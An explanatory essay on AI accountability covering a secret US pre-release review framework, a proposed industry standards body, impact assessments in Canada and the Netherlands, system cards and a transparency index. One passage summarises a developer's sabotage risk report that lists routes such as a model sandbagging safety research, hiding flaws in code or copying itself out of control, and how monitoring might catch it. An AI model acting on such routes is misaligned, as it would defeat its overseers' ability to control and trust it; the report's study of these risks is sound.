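President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 told officials to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. The order also set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*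 (2026).

Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, after Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily broadcast the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. The order does not require publication, and the next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies.

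The public knows about the framework's contents mostly through unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August described a framework that excludes open models and applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September added that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Officials had not let companies scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting, so even participants were working largely from memory.

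*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request on 7 August and then sued. The two sides reached an agreement about the documents in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key ones.

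Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of 30 October, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. The government withheld one of them, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", under three exemptions, including Exemption 1, which protects classified information. The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the government classified some of the text later or the official was speaking imprecisely.

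There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and a list of dangerous cyber tasks might help attackers. The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules on confidentiality, the definition of a covered model, or the names of the "trusted partners" who may get early access. A government could publish those and withhold the test questions.

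The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) objects that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge the review. Other outsiders are worse off. If a developer releases a powerful model without a review, they cannot tell whether the developer ignored the framework or was not covered by it. If officials did review the model, the public has no text for judging whether they did so properly.

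Secrecy also weakens the framework as a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that firms left out of the briefings may not join because they know too little about the framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) cites critics who warn that the government may be giving the companies it briefed a head start.

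### The proposed industry standards body

While officials were writing the framework, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed giving much of the same work to a body outside government. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. The industry pays for it and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

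Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the plan Hassabis published on 14 July. Developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. The watchdog would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The plan would cover open and closed models from any country. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

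Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Within three days of Hassabis's publication, the White House was reviewing a proposal similar to the FINRA model, developed with the Treasury secretary's involvement, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

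OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

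The fullest available account of the plan outside The Information is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It relays that the government-backed version stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing unit.

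A body like this could fill gaps in the published standards above, none of which specifies what a developer must test a frontier model for or what it should report when a test goes wrong. The people who know most about such tests mostly work for the companies involved, and they could probably write a usable standard sooner than an ISO committee.

But much of FINRA's strength comes from law. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to it, so they cannot escape a rule by resigning. FINRA generally has to submit its rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. FINRA can fine or expel members, who can appeal to the SEC. Without government oversight, the AI body would have none of these powers or checks unless its founders built in substitutes, and Stan notes that reports of the plan do not describe its enforcement powers. The reports also do not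 say whether the standards would be public or whether outsiders could bring complaints.

Competitors have a further reason for suspicion, because the three founders could end up writing standards that apply mainly to themselves at first, and later to rivals whose models become capable enough. As 李 describes the plan, the body would also set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, and Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round. The Straits Times quotes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and said the dispute was over who writes the rules.

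## How an impact assessment is made

Even with a good standard to cite, a challenger needs a record of what the developer did and what it expected to happen. An impact assessment can supply that record. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst writes in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that an assessment is meant to make the people who build a system think through its effects while it is still easy to change, and to document their decisions and reasons so that outsiders and lawmakers can use them later.

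### From environmental law to algorithms

The method comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, which the US Congress passed in 1969. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, including private ones that need federal money or a permit, before approving them. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency prepares an environmental impact statement, which compares the proposal with reasonable alternatives and with doing nothing. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments and responds to them in the final version.

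Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues, describes a case from Wyoming, where in 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land. Anadarko hired consultants, who surveyed the air, soil, water, wildlife and historic remains, graded the likely damage and recommended ways to reduce it. They also compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which was responsible for the land and made the final decision, published the study and invited comments before it issued the permit.

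The Act does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. As Selbst recounts, the Supreme Court held in 1980 that the law was essentially procedural, so an agency that has properly considered environmental effects may still put other goals first. But an inadequate study can still put a project at risk. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the Dakota Access oil pipeline to shut down because the government had not prepared a full impact statement, though an appeals court let the oil keep flowing.

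Governments later applied the method to privacy. A 2002 US law requires federal agencies to assess how new systems will handle personal information, and normally to publish the result. The EU's GDPR requires both companies and public bodies to carry out a data protection impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, but it does not require them to publish it.

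Human rights impact assessments are mostly voluntary. Facebook commissioned one in 2018, after people had used its platform to incite violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. The consultancy BSR interviewed about 60 people and made recommendations, and Facebook published the report. Data & Society criticise the assessment because it came after the violence, it never used the word "refugee" although more than half a million Rohingya had fled, and no outside body could make Facebook act on it. Facebook did not need anyone's approval to keep operating, whereas Anadarko had needed a permit.

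### The AI Now proposal

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) adapted the environmental model to automated decision systems. The paper, written for the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, focuses on public agencies that use software, for example to evaluate teachers or predict where crimes will happen.

Under the proposal, an agency begins the assessment before it commits to a system. It first publishes its own definition of an automated decision system. This is hard to write because a very broad definition would cover the spell-checker in a word processor, while a very narrow one might leave out the software that assigns children to schools. The agency then discloses the systems it uses or plans to use, with their purpose, reach and timetable. It assesses each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and explains how it will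 deal with any problems. It also publishes a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running.

The public can then comment, asking questions or presenting evidence that the agency overlooked. If the agency does not correct a failing, people can take the matter to an oversight body or a court during what the proposal calls a due process challenge period. Grounds for a challenge include failing to disclose a system, letting a supplier make excessive claims of trade secrecy, or missing an important concern in the assessment. A successful challenge could prevent the agency from using the system. Agencies would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years, with a lighter update if little had changed.

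Reisman and colleagues wanted these rules to apply however an agency obtained its software. The data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists exposed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues also wanted agencies to make suppliers waive trade secrecy over the results of performance and bias tests.

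The proposal provides most of what a challenger needs: a record, early publication, outside researchers to check it, and a court that can require an answer and impose a consequence. It is weaker on the public standard, because each agency decides what it will assess and the proposal sets no limit on acceptable bias. It would also cover private developers only when they supply the government.

### Canada's questionnaire

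The Canadian government chose a quicker method, a scored questionnaire. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and federal departments had until April 2020 to comply. It requires them to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. As of May 2026, officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department has done to manage the risk, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and each scored answer carries a fixed number of points.

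| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15 percent from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

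Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, which is 56 percent of the maximum and puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 80.75, or 48 percent, and the system drops to Level II. With 61, it would stay in Level III. A single mitigation point can therefore change which safeguards the directive requires, because they depend on the level. The table shows the main safeguards after a 2023 revision of the directive.

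| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
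| Explanation | General, for common results | For people refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Backup plans | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions.

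The tool's instructions require officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. On risk questions, this could make a risky system look safer than it is, because a department that has not investigated a danger gets the same score as one that has ruled it out. The rule is cautious for mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm.

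Officials complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into service. They must publish the final version on the government's open-data portal and update it when the system changes. They do not have to publish the earlier version, although comparing the two could show outsiders which answers the department had changed.

At impact Level II and above, an outside expert checks the department's work. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) recommends allowing one to three months for this review. Reviewers can come from government, universities, civil society or private firms. They first compare the department's answers with its supporting documents to confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. They then examine the data,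 the model, fairness, privacy and security. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into service.

The department selects the reviewer and may pay for the review. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest to disclose and manage. Under the guide, the department should also consider publishing a response that explains any recommendations it rejected, but it does not have to. A more basic weakness is that the department's own answers determine whether anyone reviews them. If the department underestimates the risk enough to reach Level I, no reviewer will check its answers, even though catching such a mistake would have been the reviewer's first task.

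The directive binds federal departments, not private developers. A company that sells software to a department may have to supply documents for the assessment, and any company can use the questionnaire voluntarily because the government publishes it under an open licence. But the directive would not require the developer in the invented kidney example, which sells its drug-dosing model to hospitals, to assess anything.

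### A worked example from employment insurance

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model for sorting a backlog of old unemployment claims. The department has to recalculate a claim when new information arrives, about 300,000 times a year and more than 1.7 million times during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims with no predicted change, and officers can concentrate on the others.

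| Part | Answers that scored points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Without the system, the service would not be timely or efficient (2) | 2 |
| Algorithm | None: the method is not secret or difficult to explain | 0 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance (1) | 1 |
| Impact | Partial automation (2); reversible effects (1); brief effects (1); little or no effect on rights, on dignity and privacy, on health, on economic interests and on the environment (1 each) | 9 |
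| Data | Personal information (4), used in decisions about the same people (2); several data sources (4); links to other computer systems (4); security class, control of the data, and collection of the training and input data (1 each) | 18 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **30** |

The department earned 29 mitigation points, including one for consulting colleagues inside government, but none for consulting anyone outside it. That was too few for the 15 percent deduction, so the final score was also 30. This is about 18 percent of today's maximum, although the department used an earlier version of the tool, whose maximum may have been different. The result was Level I, which required no peer review, notice to claimants or direct human involvement in decisions.

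Sixty percent of the points came from the questions about data. The answers about the effects on claimants contributed only nine points, partly because the department judged every effect minimal. It also said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, which a group representing unemployed people might dispute.

An outsider can question other answers too. The department scored four risk points for connecting the model to other computer systems, then a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other, and these answers can hardly both be right. It also reported that the model was 90 percent accurate at recognising claims where the benefit stays the same. That could mean that the model finds 90 percent of the unchanged claims, or that 90 percent of the claims it marks as unchanged really are. Only the second figure would show how often the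 department might wrongly close a claim from someone owed money.

As safeguards, officers check a random sample of the claims with no expected change and recalculate any claim if the person asks about it. But people are less likely to ask if nobody has told them that a model sorted their file, and Level I does not require the department to tell them.

Selbst objects to the use of fixed questions. A yes-or-no answer can show that a system draws on several sources of data, but not why the designers chose them or what effects they expected. A questionnaire can also cover only the problems its writers thought of. He prefers open questions because the answers could include something a regulator did not know to ask about.

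The Canadian form also includes some written answers, which do not affect the score. In the employment-insurance assessment, the department gave the same two sentences about reducing the backlog as its answer to six questions, including why the effects on people's rights and privacy would be small. Open questions are therefore useful only if someone can send back uninformative answers, and no peer reviewer does this at Level I.

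### Who decides what counts as an impact

Data & Society argue that all impact assessments, even ones that look as different as the Canadian questionnaire and the environmental statement, have the same ten components. They derived the list from environmental, fiscal, human rights, privacy and data protection assessments, and identified ways each component tends to fail.

| Component | What it settles | One way it fails |
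|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm supports the assessment | The law is too vague to be effective |
| Actor and forum | Who answers for the system, and to whom | The company acts as its own forum |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment | Broad exemptions make it easy to avoid |
| Time frame | When it happens and whether anyone repeats it | It comes too late to change the system |
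| Public access | Who can read it | Few people can follow the technical language |
| Public consultation | Whose views the assessors seek | The views make no difference |
| Method | How the assessors gather and weigh evidence | A checklist misses new kinds of harm |
| Assessors | Who does the work | They depend on the industry's goodwill |
| Impacts | Which measurable effects count | The measures leave out some of the harm |
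| Harms and redress | What people suffer and how they can have it put right | People who are harmed cannot report it |

An impact assessment measures impacts, which stand in for the harms people experience. If the harm is unfairly losing the chance of a job, the impact might be a difference between a hiring system's error rates for men and women. A measured impact can improve while a harm gets worse. An assessor who measures only the accuracy of a facial recognition system will record an improvement when it makes fewer mistakes, but people who stay away from a protest because the system could identify them are worse off if it works well.

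Someone therefore has to decide which harms to turn into impacts, and Data & Society argues that this decision can't be separated from deciding who is responsible for what. If an assessment covers only error rates, a developer may have to answer for its error rates, but people with a different complaint will find nothing in the document to cite. So whoever defines the impacts largely decides what outsiders can hold the developer accountable for. This is why the researchers want a wide range of people, including those at risk of harm, to help design the assessment as well as comment on the result.

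On soft law, they conclude that "voluntary commitments to auditing and transparency do not constitute accountability". They follow Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to answer to a forum. A company that decides to assess itself, chooses the impacts and then decides what to do about them fills both roles. They accept that such commitments can still have important effects, and that the public can act as a loose forum through boycotts or damage to a company's reputation, although it needs to see the assessment first.

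### Why developers keep discretion

Selbst argues that private developers would still have a great deal of control over impact assessments even if a law required them to carry them out, because only the developers know how they built their systems and which alternatives they tried. A regulator has to leave the questions fairly open and rely on the company's staff to answer them in good faith. The company will then tend to interpret its duty in ways that limit its costs and legal risks.

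Selbst supports this with research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Many created diversity offices, policies and training courses, and judges came to treat these as evidence of compliance even where discrimination continued. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the documents and procedures a rule requires without changing the conduct the rule is meant to change. A developer could do the same by writing a thorough assessment of a product it did not intend to change. Selbst doubts that professional outside assessors would solve the problem, since they would depend on the companies for work.

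In the published article, Selbst expects assessments to improve design only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". He still wants them, mainly because an incomplete record is better than none. In the United States, an employer accused of using a biased hiring model may be able to defend it if there was no available alternative that discriminated less. Claimants and judges can test that defence only if they know which alternatives the developer considered and why it rejected them. Developers now have little reason to record this. Requiring them to do so would produce useful evidence even from a company that saw it as a chore.

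Regulators could also learn from many assessments at once. If several developers reported the same problem with a type of training data, a later law could address it. Companies in an industry often copy one another, so a few that took assessments seriously might gradually change what others consider normal.

Selbst concedes that assessments may be the wrong choice where a technology needs strict rules immediately, and gives facial recognition as a possible example. He also worries that reformers may get "only one bite at the apple", in which case a modest law on assessments could use up the chance to pass a stronger one. He hopes to use the record from an assessment in court, but a company's lawyers would have every reason to keep that record short.

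Selbst's view of publication differs from the argument for soft law. He thinks developers might write more vaguely if competitors and critics were going to read their assessments, so he suggests that a regulator could see the full assessments and publish the general lessons. That might serve lawmakers well, but it would not help the kidney patients' group, who needed to know about one company's cancelled trial.

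His argument also depends on assessments being compulsory. Without a law, the developer decides whether to carry out an assessment, and no regulator is entitled to read the parts the developer withholds. Voluntary assessments therefore have the weaknesses he describes without all of the benefits.

### System cards and risk reports

The developers of the most capable AI models rarely use the term "impact assessment", but they publish two kinds of document that serve a similar purpose. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the developer ran on it and the safeguards it added. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and some later cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are well over a hundred pages long. System cards typically cover whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether it could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and whether it deceives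 its users. In a risk report, the developer uses such results to argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are overall.

These documents have the advantage of being more detailed than Canada's questionnaire. Developers describe their experiments at length and often include embarrassing results. They can also describe a new kind of risk without having to fit it into a multiple-choice answer written years earlier.

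In other respects, system cards offer less than older kinds of impact assessment. An environmental statement compares a project with its alternatives, including not going ahead, while a system card more often compares a model with its predecessor. A developer usually publishes the card on the day it releases the model, so outsiders cannot comment before the release is decided. The card also mainly covers tests the developer ran. If the company in the kidney example had published a card, it could have reported every completed test accurately without mentioning the trial it dropped.

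Like Canada's impact levels, developers' safety frameworks link the result of an assessment to the safeguards that should follow. But the Treasury Board sets the levels for departments, while a developer writes its own thresholds and can revise them.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026) assesses the risk that the model, while working inside an organisation such as Anthropic, might tamper with systems or decisions on its own in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

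The report's method is good. It sets out specific routes to disaster, such as the model deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, or copying itself out of the company's control. For each route, it considers what the model was capable of, whether tests had found signs of hidden goals, and whether monitoring would be likely to catch an attempt. Critics can therefore challenge a particular step in the argument. Anyone can also download the report, although the company decides what to leave out.

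When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised reports of this kind for future models because they were approaching one of its capability thresholds. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, also from February 2026, committed the company to broader risk reports every three to six months. The mandate for the sabotage report thus came mainly from Anthropic's own policy, although a California law had begun in January to require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

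The time frame is weaker, because the report could inform Anthropic's decision but came out shortly after the model, too late for the public to influence that decision. Anthropic's staff were the assessors, although METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed their work. The clearest weakness concerns the actor and the forum, because Anthropic assessed the risk, judged it acceptable and released the model without needing anyone's permission.

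Anthropic does not report consulting people who might be affected. It could fairly reply that a catastrophe might affect everyone, and that most people know little about how a language model might sabotage a computer system. Kidney patients, by contrast, know things about their illness that a developer may not. But the report also rests on a judgement that a small chance of disaster is worth taking, and Hadfield and Clark would not leave that kind of choice between values to private parties.

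The report deliberately covers only the impacts of what the model might do of its own accord, so it leaves out criminals who misuse the model, workers who lose their jobs and patients who receive bad advice. Anthropic examines some of these subjects elsewhere, including in its system cards, but again it chooses which ones. The report describes measures to prevent sabotage but gives people no procedure for seeking redress, such as compensation or a correction, if those measures fail.

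## What outsiders learn from published assessments

A published assessment lets people object to a system only if it contains usable information, appears in time, and reaches someone who understands it. An objector needs to know which version of the system the assessment covers, what the system does and to whom, how often it makes mistakes and for which groups, and why the organisation made its main choices. A statement that the organisation has assessed the risks supplies none of this. The organisation also has to update the assessment when the system changes.

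Not everyone affected by a system has to read its published assessment. A person refused a visa can rely on a lawyer, an ombudsman or a journalist to go through a technical report. In the invented kidney example, the patients' group needed one sentence about the cancelled trial, published a few weeks before release, and a doctor who could explain why the trial mattered.

### Canada's register of AI systems

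In November 2025, Canada's federal government launched its first public register of the AI systems it uses. The minister responsible called the register "an important step in building public trust", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, which belong to 42 of the more than 200 federal institutions. The researchers counted the answers in fixed fields, such as who developed each system and who uses it. They then coded the written descriptions for information about the algorithm, the administrative process around it and the judgement left to staff, and noted which subjects were missing. They studied what departments wrote, not how the systems perform. They also did not measure whether separate coders would agree, which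 matters little for the counts but more for judgements such as whether an entry plays down uncertainty.

About 86 percent of the systems are tools for government employees, who often use them to search documents, summarise text or translate. But a tool that only officials use can still affect the public. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry gives almost no indication of how officers treat a match, so travellers whom it repeatedly flagged could not tell from the entry whether a match automatically triggers a check or is only advice to the officer.

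Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise its errors, and many do not mention errors at all. The register has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to summarise visa applications. Lawyers blame it for generic refusals, but the immigration department maintains that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool and not AI. Whoever defines AI decides what outsiders get to see, as with the definition of an automated decision system in the AI Now proposal.

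Das and colleagues conclude that registers of this kind risk offering "visibility without contestability". That is a fair description of the entries, but the government's *Progress on AI in government* page calls the register a "minimum viable product", which officials assembled from existing sources to gather feedback. They planned a second version by the end of 2026. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* lists what the register should eventually contain, including how departments trained each model, how they measure success and what they have done about bias.

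Short register entries would matter less if they linked to longer documents. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law scholar Teresa Scassa suggested linking each entry to any published impact assessment, or at least stating whether the department had done one. The fields that Das and colleagues list include neither the link nor the statement. The register describes the model that sorts old unemployment claims as "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change". A reader would have to find the assessment separately to learn about the model's accuracy or whom the department consulted.

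### How many Canadian assessments are public

Canadian departments have published few assessments. Soon after the directive on automated decisions took effect, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board, which wrote the directive. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported 18 on the government's portal in April 2024. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 by that August.

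Nobody outside government can say how many assessments there should have been. Joanna Redden of Western University spent two years compiling a database of automated tools from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. In April 2024 it listed 303 tools, 95 percent of them used by federal agencies. Das and colleagues cite a finding that only 4 percent of the 303 had a public government assessment.

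The true compliance rate is probably higher than 4 percent. The government told CTV News that the directive covers only uses with a direct impact on people or businesses, which excludes tools such as the one used to find marine mammals in aerial photographs. Some of Redden's entries were also experiments that departments had abandoned. Calculating the rate would require a list of the systems the directive covers, and neither Redden's database nor the new register identifies them.

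Departments report on their own compliance. In a parliamentary briefing, IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), the immigration department stated that it had received a perfect score on the directive in the latest internal management review and had published more assessments than any other department. Outsiders have no independent way to check the score. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* supports the claim about publication, since it found that nearly half of the published assessments covered that department's systems.

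Publication has also come late. The government's draft *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive was unclear about when departments had to release an assessment and did not require them to release anything about peer reviews. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), amendments in April 2023 required departments to publish both before launch.

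The best-known case of a late assessment is ArriveCAN, the app that travellers to Canada had to use during the pandemic. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the only available assessment came a year and a half after the app, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The government's portal dates the assessment to 27 October 2021, but its title mentions only the recognition of vaccination certificates, a feature the government had added that summer. The assessment was therefore months late for the feature it covered, not a year and a half. Whether the rest of the app needed an assessment depends on how much the app decided automatically.

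### A visa-sorting tool and the people it sorts

The immigration department's assessment of its tool for sorting visitor-visa applications is one of the better documented, because the department also published a peer review by the National Research Council. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the two documents with what applicants discuss on Reddit.

The assessment shows that the tool sorts applications by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some applicants, but cannot refuse anyone. Officers make every refusal, without seeing the tool's analysis. However, only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, and the assessment gives little detail on which features of an application the tool uses or how sorting affects what happens next. It mentions bias tests, audit trails and change logs, but repeatedly states that many of them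 are not public.

The peer review contains more of the technical detail an expert critic would want. It identifies the model as a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple tests, and describes how the department handled the small number of refusals in its training data. The reviewers recommended trying more complex models, and the department replied that it had kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. The department gave a reasoned public answer to a technical criticism, though the critic was another government body.

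To study the applicants' side, the researchers collected some 3,200 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the groups specifically about visitor visas, about 5 percent of the total. In one post, a user asked why officials had refused a friend a transit visa for lack of money when the friend had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours. Other users compared waiting times or tried to work out how much money was enough, and the posts hardly ever mentioned an algorithm.

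These posts are not a representative sample, and they do not show that the tool harmed anyone, since officers decide refusals and waiting times have many causes. But they do show what the published documents leave out. The department rated the tool's effect on rights as "little to no impact", partly because the tool can only approve applications, not refuse them. But an application it does not approve has to wait for an officer, and a long wait can make someone miss a birth or lose a job offer. To object on that ground, an applicants' group would need waiting times by application category and nationality, not just a description of the decision tree.

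### A Dutch city's welfare tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes an unnamed Dutch city where researchers could compare a register entry with the assessment behind it. The city's register listed 18 algorithms in use, including Avola, which helps caseworkers decide whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its makers wrote to match the law, rather than learning from data, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

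Four of the study's eight participants worked for the city, two for a municipal ombudsman and two for civil society organisations. The researchers interviewed the city's staff and held a first workshop with the other four to discuss the register. Six of the eight then took part in mapping workshops, one for city staff and one for the outsiders. Each participant received a printed diagram of Avola and the institutions around it, based mainly on the register, and added what was missing or unclear. The researchers combined the diagrams and used a method from industrial safety engineering to trace how someone might wrongly lose benefits and be unable to put it right.

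The register recorded the two assessments of Avola only as "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes". The first is a Dutch assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and the second is the GDPR's data protection assessment. The participants from civil society asked who had carried them out, when, and whether they applied to the version of Avola now in use. The entry didn't include this information. One of the ombudsman's two staff members thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and both were more interested in what happens to a citizen than in how the system works.

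The city then let the researchers, though not the other participants, read the rights assessment. They found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights, but they did find that the city kept no figures on Avola's errors. The city answered the form's question about how it measured errors by saying they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The assessment also mentioned legal tests before launch without describing them. A city employee attributed the thin answers to a lack of expertise or resources.

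A challenger would most want to know the missing error figures. If the city handles each complaint separately and nobody counts the errors, a mistake in one of Avola's rules could affect many claimants while each case looks like an isolated slip. The researchers present this as a possible failure, not one they observed. An ombudsman investigating a complaint could ask for the assessment, but would learn only that the city believed errors were rare.

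This example covers one tool in one city that volunteered its documents. Organisations less willing to share theirs may well have worse assessments behind their entries. Publishing the city's full assessment would have helped mainly by showing how little the city had measured, and someone could then have asked it to measure more.

### Effects on the organisations that publish

Registers may do some good even if few people read them. De Troya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that registers can have a "disciplinary effect" on public bodies and called filling them in a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". To complete an entry, an organisation has to find out which algorithms it uses, identify their risks and check that it has safeguards.

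The finding is plausible, because a large organisation often has no complete list of its own software. It also fits Selbst's hope that having to write things down will change how some organisations think. But the effect depends on how demanding the form is. The Dutch city could truthfully answer "yes" twice without counting any errors, and a field for the error rate would have put more pressure on it. Better internal order also doesn't give outsiders any influence. The Rotterdam Court of Auditors, a municipal watchdog, concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom Rotterdam's register was meant to inform.

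### What AI companies disclose

AI developers do not have to fill in a government questionnaire, so academics have drawn up their own. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (including its capabilities and risks) and what happens after release. A developer gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

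| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, an open research project) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

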